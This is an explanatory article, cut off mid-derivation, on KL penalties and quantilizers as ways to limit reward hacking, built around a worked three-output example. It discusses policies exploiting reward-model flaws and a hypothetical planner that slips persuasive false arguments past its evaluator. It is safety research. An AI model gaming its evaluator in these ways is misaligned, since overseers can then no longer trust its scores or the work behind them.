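# KL Penalties and Quantilizers: Limiting How Far an Optimiser Moves from a Base Distribution

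## Why optimisers find the errors in their scores

KL-regularised optimisation and quantilization are two methods for getting useful work out of an AI system that pursues an imperfect score. Both start from behaviour that people have some reason to trust, such as that of a model that imitates human writers, and limit how far the system moves from it in search of a higher score. The first method is named after the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The second samples only from the best-scoring fraction of the trusted behaviour.

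Optimisers need a limit because designers can rarely write everything they care about into a score. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose score would have to weigh arrival time, passenger comfort, traffic law and other things, many of them hard to measure. In practice, designers give the car a stand-in for that score. Chatbot developers have the same difficulty. They usually train a second model, a reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then adjust the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Stand-ins like these can work well on ordinary behaviour and still fail badly once a system optimises them.

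### A small example

An *output* is whatever the system chooses, such as an answer, an action, a plan or a trajectory of actions. The *policy*, π, is the probability distribution from which the system draws its outputs. The designers keep the policy close to a reference distribution called the *base distribution*, π0. An *evaluator*, which may be a person, a model or a formula, gives each output a *proxy reward*. The *true utility* of an output is its worth to the designers, and the *hidden cost* is the amount, never negative, by which the proxy reward exceeds the true utility. An *exploit* is an output with a high proxy reward and a low true utility.

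Take a system with only three outputs.

| Output | Probability under π0 | Proxy reward | Hidden cost | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.099999 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Exploit | 0.000001 | 20 | 1,000 | −980 |

A system that samples from the base distribution produces the exploit about once in a million outputs. Its expected hidden cost is 0.000001 × 1,000 = 0.001 per output, which is negligible compared with its average proxy reward of about 0.2. A system that maximises the proxy reward produces the exploit every time. It scores 20, but its true utility is −980, because its hidden cost is now 1,000 per output, a million times higher. That factor of a million is the exploit's *density ratio*, π(y)/π0(y), which measures how many times more likely the policy is to produce an output y than the base distribution is.

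KL divergence condenses these ratios into one number. It is the average of the logarithm of the density ratio, over outputs drawn from the policy:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π0(y))

Divergence calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Suppose a policy gives the ordinary output half the time and the good output the other half. Its divergence from the base is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.099999), or −0.294 + 0.805, which is about 0.51 nats. For the maximiser, the sum has a single term, log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it is infinite if the policy ever produces an output to which the base gives zero probability.

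### The optimiser's curse

The example deliberately puts its one large error on the highest score, but selection produces a similar pattern without such a design. Even if an evaluator's errors on each option average out to zero, someone who always takes the highest-scoring option will tend to be disappointed, because a high score is partly a sign of merit and partly a sign of an error in the option's favour. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses this effect in business decisions.

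The proof takes one line, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out. Write V for an option's score and μ for its true value. Let i be the option with the highest score and j the option that is truly best. Then

V_i − μ_i ≥ V_i − μ_j ≥ V_j − μ_j

The first step holds because no option has a higher true value than j, and the second because no option has a higher score than i. The right-hand side averages zero, since the evaluator has no bias on j. So on average, the winner's score is at least as high as its true value.

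The overstatement grows with the number of options compared. Ben-Haim reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for options of equal true value whose scores have independent, normally distributed errors. With three options, the winner's score is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error, with four by 1.03, and with ten by 1.54. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* puts the figure for thirty options at about two. The growth is slow, but a search over paragraphs of text or plans of action covers far more than thirty candidates.

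Real differences between the options reduce the expected disappointment, though less than Smith and Winkler first thought. When three options have true values of −1, 0 and 1, in units of the error's standard deviation, the best option gets the highest score 73% of the time. The original paper put the expected disappointment in this case at 0.22, but *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed a simulation error and raised the figure to 0.54.

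Selection can inflate the score of even a single candidate, if the candidate is kept only when it scores well. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a language-model system that proposes changes to itself and accepts those that appear to help. Suppose a change makes the system worse by e, and the measurement is right on average but has an error with standard deviation e. The system accepts the change only when the error is favourable and larger than e, and in those cases the measurement overstates the change's benefit by about 1.53e on average.

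Unequal errors make the problem worse, because the option we know least about is the most likely to be scored far too high. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gave an example with ten boxes of coins. One box is labelled 50, which is accurate to within one coin. The other nine have labels that could be off by as much as 19, and the highest of these labels is 60. All nine actually hold 45 coins, so anyone who picked the box with the highest label would get one of the worse boxes.

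Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as noisy evidence and combine it, by Bayes' rule, with a prior estimate of what such options are usually worth. This lowers high scores, especially the least reliable ones. With this correction, the decision-maker would have chosen the right box. But it requires a sound prior and a sound estimate of how noisy each score is, and several commenters doubted that anyone has these outside textbook cases. If every option has the same prior and the same noise, the correction doesn't change the ranking, so the decision-maker picks the same option but expects less from it.

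None of this yet explains a true utility of −980, because ordinary noise makes an outcome fall short of its score but does not make it disastrous. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) considers a proxy reward equal to the true reward plus independent noise, where both are normally distributed. The expected true reward then rises linearly with the proxy reward, and the slope equals the true reward's share of the total variance. Harder optimisation therefore always raises the expected true reward, but by less than it raises the proxy. In their experiments, Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. As the policy moved away from its starting point, however, the gold reward first rose and then fell. They conclude that either the noise is not normally distributed or there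 are errors of another kind.

### Where the large errors lie

Designers fit an evaluator to a sample of outputs, which reduces its average error on similar outputs. This corrects large errors on common types of output but leaves large errors on very rare types, because those barely affect the average. In the running example, a sample of 100,000 draws from the base distribution would contain no exploits about nine times in ten.

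In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) give a simple example of how bad this can get. The decision is a number t between 0 and 1, such as a dose. The true benefit rises linearly from 0 to a maximum of 1 at t = 0.99, then falls linearly to 0 at t = 1. An analyst with unlimited data, spread evenly over all doses, fits a straight line through the origin. The line has a slope of 0.995 and a mean squared error of about 0.003, so by the usual test it is an excellent model. Its prediction is highest at t = 1, where the predicted benefit is 0.995 and the true benefit is 0. The data contain no random noise, and a second analyst with fresh data would fit the same line and confirm the result.

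The function in their example has a cliff, which they admit is unusual. They needed it because the example has only one dimension. A model with hundreds of input features has far more room for small regions of large error.

Laidlaw and colleagues use the same idea to define a proxy as a score that correlates with the true reward over the states and actions of a base policy. In a traffic simulator, average vehicle speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as the cars are driven the way humans drive. Under this definition, the proxy and the true reward can differ by any amount in situations that the base policy rarely or never reaches. They call it reward hacking when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it is under the base policy.

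Reward models for language fit this picture fairly well. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to search for answers that a leading reward model scored highly and a different reward model scored poorly. It found that well-regarded reward models gave high scores to answers with no punctuation and answers with random text in the middle, both of which people rarely write. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes an exception, a reward model that had come to overrate answers containing an apology. Training pushed the policy towards apologies until the process collapsed. Apologies are common in ordinary text, so a filter that rejected individual answers for being rare might not have caught this error.

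### Agents that aim at a high evaluation

One argument in AI alignment goes further than the curse. It concerns an agent whose whole aim is a high evaluation. Suppose a system draws up treatment plans for patients, and a model of an experienced doctor rates them. Some plans rate highly because they would cure the patient. Others rate highly because of a flaw in the model doctor. For example, a plan might contain a persuasive but false argument, or a string of text that makes the model output an absurd number. Nothing in the agent's aim favours the cures. If any flaw lets a plan rate higher than the best cure, then the correct solution to the problem as the designers posed it is a plan that exploits a flaw, and a more capable search is more likely to find it. The agent is in effect looking for adversarial inputs to its own evaluator. The same reasoning applies to systems with simpler goals,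 such as watering a garden.

The argument assumes that the optimiser aims at the high rating itself and that it searches a rich space of plans. A person who thinks of three ways to spend a Sunday and picks the one that sounds best is using ratings, but she isn't searching for whatever plan she would rate highest. And if an optimiser only chooses from a short list that its designers have already vetted, there is no flaw for it to find.

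Checking a plan may be easier than inventing one, so an evaluator could plausibly keep up with plans made in good faith. It is much less likely to keep up when a search has shaped the plans around its blind spots. Proponents of this argument conclude that designers should avoid agents that search for plans an evaluator will rate highly, and they doubt that quantilizing fixes the design.

How much of this applies to a language model after RLHF is less clear, because a system trained with rewards need not adopt reward as its own goal. But the training process can search for errors in the score whatever the model's aims are. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, points out that the "adversary" may just be stochastic gradient descent, the routine that adjusts a network's weights. When an evaluator supplies the training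 signal, exploiting that evaluator is part of the training objective.

When an optimiser exploits errors in its score, the bad inputs come from the system that the evaluator is supposed to guide. In the better-known kind of adversarial attack, they come from an outsider, who might doctor a photograph so that a classifier mislabels it or write a prompt that gets a chatbot to break its rules. A company can vet its users or block an outside attacker, but here nobody is hostile. The FAR.AI essay rates the risk of exploitation as high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward model and as low to medium for imitation learning, where the only pressure is to match human demonstrations. Designers still want to optimise because imitation reaches only around human performance.

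### Three ways to respond

Designers can build a better evaluator. Bukharin and colleagues added the bad answers they had found to the reward model's training data and repeated the search. After two rounds their attack no longer worked, and RLHF could run for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared. But this shows robustness to only one method of attack, and the history of such defences is discouraging. The FAR.AI essay describes how its researchers beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in 97% of games with an opponent trained using less than 14% of KataGo's compute. More detailed evaluators can also fail. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports policies that got near-perfect scores from process reward models, which score each step of a piece of reasoning, while their actual accuracy stagnated. Adding a second evaluator does little if it shares the first one's blind spot. Bastani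 and colleagues simulated the assignment of refugees to cities in a world where no assignment could beat chance, and standard methods still reported employment gains of around 60%.

Another response is to subtract a fixed penalty from the score of any output the designers recognise as harmful. This works only for the exploits they have thought of. Laidlaw and colleagues similarly argue that constraints in reinforcement learning move the difficulty from specifying the reward to specifying the constraints and their weights.

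The remaining response is to limit how far the policy may move from the base distribution. This requires no list of exploits, but it relies on exploits being rare under the base distribution. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, state the standard version, which is to choose the policy with the highest expected proxy reward among those whose KL divergence from the base is at most K nats.

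They also ask how large K should be, given that the proxy comes from a finite number M of human comparisons between outputs. In their model, outputs have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ, and a given prompt makes a fraction p of them relevant. The gain in true reward over the base is then at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

A larger budget raises this ceiling only until K reaches the logarithm. With pM equal to 1,000, that happens at 7.6 nats, and a thousand times as many comparisons would raise it only to 14.5. Beyond that point, a larger budget risks over-optimisation with no prospect of further gain. But the formula describes average gains under well-behaved rewards, and a normal distribution almost rules out an output like the exploit in the table, which has a probability of one in a million and a loss of 1,000.

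## The KL penalty and the policy it produces

A KL budget forbids the policy to move more than a set distance from the base distribution. A KL penalty allows any distance but subtracts a cost for it. The objective is then

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖π0)

where r(y) is the proxy reward of output y and β is a positive number that the designers choose. The first term is the expected proxy reward. β works as a price, in units of reward per nat. At β = 2, moving one nat away from the base is worthwhile only if it raises the expected proxy reward by more than two points.

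The objective comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent pursues a reward while staying close to a prior policy. *Sequence Tutor* (2016) traces the field to work by Todorov, Kappen, Rawlik and others from 2007 onwards. In that paper, Natasha Jaques and colleagues applied KL control to models that generate sequences. They trained a model on data in the ordinary way, then used it as the prior policy for a new model, which they trained to earn rewards for desired properties while staying close to the original. RLHF later used the same method. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, points out that two earlier reinforcement-learning methods, REPS (2010) and MPO (2018), take the same step each time they improve a policy.

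### Deriving the best policy

The objective has an exact solution, which takes only a few lines of algebra. Start by writing the reward as a logarithm, r(y) = β log exp(r(y)/β). The reward and the penalty then fit into a single sum:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [π0(y) exp(r(y)/β)] )

The sum looks like a KL divergence, except that the expression in square brackets does not add up to 1 over all outputs. Call its total Z, so that Z = Σ π0(y) exp(r(y)/β), and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

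π*(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting π* into the sum leaves a log Z over:

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the only optimal policy, and any other policy's objective value is lower by exactly β times its divergence from π*. This requires only that Z is finite, which is always true when there are finitely many outputs with finite rewards. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof in this form and notes that it is well known. Information theorists call π* a tilted distribution, as does *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026).

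Z is usually impossible to compute for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible text. But it cancels when we compare two outputs a and b:

π*(a)/π*(b) = π0(a)/π0(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

The policy starts from the base distribution's odds and multiplies them by an exponential of the difference in reward.

### What β controls

When β is very large, the exponential is close to 1 for every output, so the policy is nearly identical to the base distribution. As β shrinks towards zero, the policy's probability concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs. If several outputs tie for the highest score, they keep the same proportions relative to each other as under the base distribution, however small β becomes.

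An output with zero probability under the base stays at zero whatever its reward, because π0(y) multiplies everything else in the formula. Any policy that did produce it would have an infinite divergence and an objective of minus infinity. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) includes this case in its version of the proof. A KL penalty can rule out an output completely only when the base gives it zero probability, which seldom happens with language models because they give some probability to practically any string. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the base gives every output some probability, then so does the optimal policy. The paper counts this as protection against collapse onto a few outputs. It also means that the penalty makes an exploit rarer but never eliminates it.

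A policy that stays near the base can keep the base's faults. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning response at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With β = 1, the best policy still gives the neutral response only 23% of the time. If the designers exaggerate the rewards to 0 and 3, this rises to 69%. Exaggeration also makes any exploit that receives the higher reward more likely, so Wang and colleagues cap the reward at B and prove that the resulting divergence from the base is at most of the order of B/β.

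The KL penalty also keeps the policy close to the base distribution on tasks with right and wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the optimal policy's odds of being right are exp(1/β) times those of the base distribution, and the relative probabilities of the right answers stay the same. The policy cannot reach complete accuracy at any positive β. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this shortfall a strict correctness gap.

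### The running example

The three outputs have proxy rewards of 0, 2 and 20. At β = 2, the ordinary output has a weight of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, the good output has a weight of 0.099999 × e^1 = 0.272, and the exploit has a weight of 0.000001 × e^10 = 0.022. Dividing each weight by their total, 1.194, gives probabilities of 75.4%, 22.8% and 1.8%. The same calculation at other values of β gives this table.

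| β | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | KL (nats) | Expected proxy reward | Expected true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base alone | 90% | 10% | 0.0001% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 86.6% | 13.4% | 0.003% | 0.006 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 84.5% | 15.5% | 0.014% | 0.015 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 75.4% | 22.8% | 1.8% | 0.235 | 0.82 | −17.6 |
| 1.5 | 47.4% | 20.0% | 32.6% | 3.97 | 6.91 | −319 |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 99.7% | 13.7 | 19.9 | −977 |

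The penalty helps only a little here. True utility peaks at about 0.24 when β is near 6, and by β = 4 it has fallen below the base distribution's. Designers who could see only the proxy reward would have no reason to stop lowering β at the peak, since the proxy reward keeps rising.

The row for β = 2 is the most worrying. The divergence is only 0.235 nats and three quarters of the outputs are ordinary, yet the expected true utility is −17.6. A policy that splits its outputs evenly between ordinary and good has more than twice the divergence, at 0.51 nats, and a true utility of 1. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved in total, so it can stay small even when the probability of a very rare output increases greatly.

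Between β = 2 and β = 1, the exploit goes from a rare output to nearly all of what the policy produces. Under the base, the exploit is 900,000 times less likely than the ordinary output, which puts it 13.7 nats behind on a log scale. Its reward adds 20/β nats. That is 5 nats at β = 4, 10 at β = 2 and 20 at β = 1, so the two are equally likely at β = 20/13.7, or about 1.46. The change is abrupt because the exploit's probability rises from close to zero to close to one as it goes from a few nats behind to a few nats ahead. The good output gains only 2 nats even at β = 1.

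The protection that rarity gives against a high reward therefore grows only logarithmically. If the exploit were a thousand times rarer, at one in a billion, it would start 20.6 nats behind in log-probability and become equally likely at a β of 0.97, about a third lower than at one in a million.

Still, that protection is doing nearly all the work. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* splits the penalty into two parts:

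−KL(π‖π0) = H(π) + Σ π(y) log π0(y)

H(π) is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random it is. The other part lowers the objective when the policy produces outputs that are improbable under the base. If the base gave all outputs equal probability, the penalty would only reward randomness. At β = 4, the policy would then produce the exploit 98% of the time, compared with 0.014% under the actual base.

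### A budget gives the same policies

Suppose the designers set a budget of K nats instead. The standard tool for maximising something under a limit is a Lagrange multiplier, which turns the limit into a price on exceeding it:

L(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β (KL(π‖π0) − K)

The term βK does not depend on the policy, so for any given β the best policy is again π*. The divergence of π* rises steadily as β falls, so it equals K at only one value of β. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) works through this calculation. In the running example, a budget of 0.235 nats gives the policy in the row for β = 2. A budget of 13.8 nats or more allows even the unrestricted maximiser, so the limit has no effect.

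The two methods behave differently when the scale of the rewards changes. If the evaluator doubles every score, a fixed penalty of β = 2 produces the policy that β = 1 used to give, and the exploit's probability rises from 1.8% to 99.7%. With a fixed budget of 0.235 nats, the probability stays at 1.8% because the multiplier doubles along with the rewards. So we need to know the scale of the rewards to interpret a given β, but not to interpret a budget in nats.

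A KL budget and a KL penalty also differ in how they treat prompts. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) applies its budget to each prompt separately. With a penalty that uses one β for all prompts, the policy moves further on prompts where the rewards vary more, which can include prompts where an exploit gets an enormous score.

### Why the direction matters

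KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order of its arguments changes what it penalises. KL(π‖π0), which machine-learning papers call the reverse KL, averages over the policy's outputs, so it is large when the policy produces things the base rarely would. The forward KL, KL(π0‖π), is large when the policy has stopped producing the base's outputs, because it averages over those instead.

The forward direction, KL(π0‖π), is a poor choice for limiting exploits. An output that the base never produces contributes nothing to it, so the policy can produce that output most of the time, provided it leaves some probability for everything else. Moving 80% of the probability onto a single rare output gives a divergence of about log 5, or 1.6 nats, and this is practically the same whether the output's probability under the base was one in a thousand or one in a billion.

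Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, derive the best policy under each direction. With the forward penalty it is

π(y) = β π0(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is a constant, larger than every reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the running example at β = 4, this policy produces the exploit about 80% of the time. Zhang and Ba also show that one could get the same policy from the reverse penalty by first transforming the rewards in a way that stretches the highest ones, which is exactly where exploits are found.

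*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves a general version of this result. Under the forward penalty, the total probability of all outputs other than the highest-scoring one is at most β(1 − p)/Δ, where p is the top output's base probability and Δ is its lead in reward over the runner-up. In the running example, this bound is 4/18, or 22%. If the top output is already rare in the base distribution, 1 − p is almost 1, so making that output even rarer barely changes the bound.

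The usual description of the forward direction makes it sound safer than this. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) calls it "mode-covering", meaning that it keeps the policy spread over everything the base does, and calls the reverse direction more "mode-seeking". In the paper's tests on mathematical reasoning with a small language model, the reverse direction worked better, probably because the forward one kept the outputs more random than was useful. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) warn in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* against relying on these labels. The labels describe fitting a distribution to a fixed target, but here the choice of penalty also changes the target, and the target of a forward penalty can be far from spread out.

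### The policy as a Bayesian posterior

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the base distribution as the prior, exp(r(y)/β) as the likelihood, and π* as the posterior. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that this is the right way to understand the formula.

This reading can be taken literally if rewards are never positive, because exp(r(y)) then lies between 0 and 1 and can be a probability. The assumption loses little generality, since subtracting a constant from every reward leaves π* unchanged. If r(y) is the logarithm of the probability that a text y is inoffensive, then at β = 1, π* is the distribution of texts that the base model would write, given that they are inoffensive. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty fits a model to this posterior, a procedure called variational inference. β sets the strength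 of the evidence. As *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains, a strong penalty produces a modest update, while a very weak one amounts to treating the evidence as close to absolute truth.

One attraction of this view is that it separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. The target is the base distribution with the probability of every text that contains a curse set to zero and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to one. Designers could train a model towards this target, or they could sample from the unchanged base model until they get a text without a curse.

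The view also explains why the optimal policy loses variety without the penalty. The objective is then just the expected reward, and putting any probability on a text that scores below the maximum lowers it. The best policy therefore produces only the top-scoring text, or the few that tie for the top. Researchers have seen symptoms such as repetitive and less fluent writing in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. Korbak and colleagues stress that this problem is separate from errors in the reward. Even with a perfect reward and an exhaustive search, the optimal policy would write one text over and over.

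They argue that a full distribution over texts is useful even for a task such as summarising a document, where one good answer may be enough, because it lets people measure how uncertain the model is. They add that the single most likely text is often of poor quality anyway.

Korbak and colleagues credit the penalty with preserving the fluency and diversity of the base model, but this depends on β. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the expected-reward term creates the pressure to collapse and the penalty only opposes it, so the penalty needs careful tuning. GX-Chen and colleagues give β = 0.001 as an example of a weak penalty. At that setting, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies an output's odds over another by e^10, or about 22,000, so a policy that collapses has correctly optimised its objective. GX-Chen and colleagues propose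 raising the reward of good but rare outputs by enough to cancel their rarity. This makes sense when the score is reliable, for instance when a program can check the answers. With an unreliable score, it would also cancel the rarity of exploits, which is the only thing holding them back.

Korbak and colleagues also conclude that reinforcement learning is not an adequate framework for fine-tuning language models. They point out that maximising reward without the divergence penalty leads to degenerate text, while a related method that minimises a divergence but is not equivalent to reinforcement learning works about as well as RLHF. This is a reasonable argument about which description is more useful, but the two are algebraically identical for the KL-penalised objective, so choosing the Bayesian one doesn't make the resulting policy any safer.

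They admit that their account does not explain why expected reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF training. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) partly explains this. If the rewards under the base have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the gain in expected reward is at most σ√(2 KL). When the rewards are exactly normal, the optimal policy reaches this limit. Tilting raises the mean by σ²/β and produces a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²) nats, so the gain is proportional to the square root of the divergence at every β. This result describes the best policy at each KL divergence, but a training run may not pass through those policies.

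The Bayesian reading treats the evaluator's score as accurate. At β = 1, a proxy reward of 20 is evidence favouring the exploit over an ordinary output by a factor of e^20, or about 485 million to one. Smith and Winkler's prior would lower such a score because it describes how much the options are worth. The prior in a KL penalty leaves the score unchanged, since it describes which outputs the base would produce. Korbak and colleagues list exploitable reward models among the limitations of RLHF.

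## The quantilizer and its guarantee

A quantilizer samples from the base distribution, restricted to its best-scoring fraction q. With q = 0.1, it picks at random from the top tenth of what the base distribution would produce. It uses the proxy reward only to rank outputs, so doubling the top-ranked exploit's score from 20 to 40 would leave its probability unchanged. Under a KL penalty, the same increase would make the exploit more likely.

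Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2015, when she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and her paper went to a workshop at the AAAI-16 conference. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, presents quantilizing as a formal version of "satisficing", or settling for an option that is good enough. If the base distribution imitates a person, the quantilizer is a compromise between that person and a maximiser.

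### The definition

Sort the outputs by proxy reward and go down the list from the top, adding up their base probabilities until the total reaches q. The output at which this happens is the boundary output, and its proxy reward is the threshold, m. Let A be the total base probability of the outputs that score above m. The q-quantilizer is then

π_q(y) = π0(y)/q, if r(y) > m

π_q(y) = 1 − A/q, if y is the boundary output

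π_q(y) = 0, if r(y) < m

The middle line gives the boundary output the leftover probability. If several outputs tie at the threshold, *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) follows Taylor in ordering them arbitrarily. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) instead divides the leftover probability among them in proportion to their base probabilities. Both rules give the same expected proxy reward.

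The fraction q is a share of the base distribution's total probability, not of the number of outputs on the list. If someone rewrote a dangerous plan in a thousand trivially different ways, all the versions together would still have only the combined probability that the base distribution gives them.

At q = 1, the quantilizer is the base distribution, so it only imitates. As q approaches zero, its probability concentrates on the highest-scoring output that the base distribution can produce. An output with a base probability of zero has zero probability for every q, as it does under a KL penalty.

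In the running example, the good output and the exploit have a combined base probability of exactly 0.1. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore drops the ordinary output and multiplies the probabilities of the other two by ten. The good output now has probability 0.99999 and the exploit 0.00001, so the expected hidden cost is 0.00001 × 1,000 = 0.01. Here are the results for other values of q.

| q | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Expected proxy reward | Expected hidden cost | Expected true utility |
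|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base) | 90% | 10% | 0.0001% | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 0.0002% | 0.40 | 0.002 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 99.999% | 0.001% | 2.00 | 0.01 | 1.99 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 99.99% | 0.01% | 2.00 | 0.1 | 1.90 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 2.02 | 1 | 1.02 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 99% | 1% | 2.18 | 10 | −7.82 |
| 0.000001 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 20 | 1,000 | −980 |

At q = 0.01, the good output is the boundary output. It already has nearly all the probability, so its density ratio stays near 10, while the exploit's rises to 100. The quantilizer can now gain only from the exploit, so true utility falls from 1.99 to 1.90. But any q between about 0.0006 and 1 does better than the base distribution, and the best result is far above the maximum of about 0.24 that a KL penalty could reach. The example favours quantilizers, because a tenth of the base distribution's outputs are good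 and only one in a million is an exploit.

### Why the hidden cost grows by at most 1/q

Taylor's guarantee holds because the density ratio of the quantilizer to the base distribution is at most 1/q for every output. The ratio is exactly 1/q for outputs above the threshold and zero for outputs below it. The boundary output has base probability B, and the outputs above it have total base probability A. The running total reaches q at the boundary output, so A + B is at least q. The quantilizer gives this output probability 1 − A/q = (q − A)/q, which is therefore at most B/q.

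Now let c(y) be the hidden cost of output y. Since c(y) is never negative, multiplying both sides of π_q(y) ≤ π0(y)/q by it and adding up over all outputs gives

Σ π_q(y) c(y) ≤ (1/q) Σ π0(y) c(y)

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most ten times the base distribution's expected hidden cost, and one with q = 0.01 has at most a hundred times. The designers only need to believe that they could tolerate ten or a hundred times the base distribution's expected hidden cost. They don't need to know which outputs are costly, or why.

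The cap also helps with an old objection to satisficing. An agent that only has to reach some standard may do so by any means, and building a maximiser is a very effective one. MIRI points out that this may be a good way to satisfice but not to quantilize. If handing decisions to a maximiser has a probability of one in a million under the base distribution, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does so with a probability of at most one in 100,000. But the cap applies to a single draw, so an agent that quantilizes separately at every step of a long task can move much further from the base distribution overall.

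### Why no other policy has a better guarantee

Of all the policies that keep the density ratio at or below 1/q, the quantilizer has the highest expected proxy reward. Under this limit, a policy can give each output y a probability of at most π0(y)/q, and its probabilities must sum to 1. The quantilizer maximizes expected proxy reward by giving the highest-scoring output as much probability as the limit allows, then the next highest, and so on until the total reaches 1.

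To prove this, take any other policy π with density ratios of at most 1/q and consider the sum

Σ (π_q(y) − π(y)) (r(y) − m)

For outputs above the threshold, both factors are positive or zero, because the quantilizer gives these outputs the most probability that the cap allows. For outputs below it, the first factor is negative or zero and the second is negative, so their product is also at least zero. Outputs at the threshold contribute nothing, so the whole sum is at least zero. The terms in m cancel because both policies' probabilities add up to 1, so the quantilizer's expected proxy reward is at least as high as that of π.

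If the designers know only that the base distribution's expected hidden cost is at most k, they need a cap on density ratios to guarantee that a policy's expected hidden cost is low. Suppose a policy makes some output a, which has a positive base probability π0(a), t times as likely as the base does. The hidden cost of a could be k/π0(a), with zero hidden cost for every other output. The base distribution's expected hidden cost would then be exactly k, and the policy's would be tk. If the policy ever produces an output that the base never does, its expected hidden cost could be arbitrarily large. Designers who know something about where the costs are might be able to find a policy that makes a few outputs much more likely and still keeps the hidden cost low.

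So a policy's worst possible hidden cost is k times its largest density ratio. Together, these results give a lower bound on true utility. If R(q) is the average proxy reward in the top fraction q, a quantilizer's expected true utility is at least

G(q) = R(q) − k/q

If any policy's largest density ratio to the base distribution is 1/q, its worst-case hidden cost is k/q. The q-quantilizer has the same worst-case hidden cost and an expected proxy reward at least as high.

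This is also why a quantilizer chooses at random. A policy that always produces one output y has a density ratio of 1/π0(y) there, which is enormous if y is a particular paragraph or plan, and the entire hidden cost could be on that output. The same problem arises if the policy always picks the output at the 90th percentile, even though that output is good without being extreme.

Designers could also cut off the top of the range and sample between the 90th and 99th percentiles. In the running example, this would remove the exploit and raise true utility slightly, from 1.99 to 2. In general, though, it concentrates the same probability on 9% of the base distribution instead of 10%, so the largest possible density ratio rises from 10 to 11.1 while the average proxy reward falls. The guarantee is therefore worse unless the designers know that the errors are concentrated at the very top. If they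 know the exact distribution of the errors, they can calculate the single best percentile and always choose it, but small mistakes about extreme errors can greatly change which percentile is best.

### Choosing q

Lowering q raises the average proxy reward R(q), because the quantilizer becomes more selective. It also raises k/q, the hidden cost that the designers have to allow for. To find the best balance, suppose that the quantilizer admits slightly more of the base distribution, so that some outputs with a score of m join the top fraction. The guarantee can be written as

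G(q) = (qR(q) − k)/q

which is an average score over the top fraction after paying a fixed charge of k. As with any average, adding outputs that score more than G raises it and adding outputs that score less lowers it. So the best quantilizer admits exactly those outputs whose proxy reward is above its own guaranteed true utility. At the best q, when scores vary smoothly, the threshold equals the guarantee. Setting m = R(q) − k/q and rearranging gives

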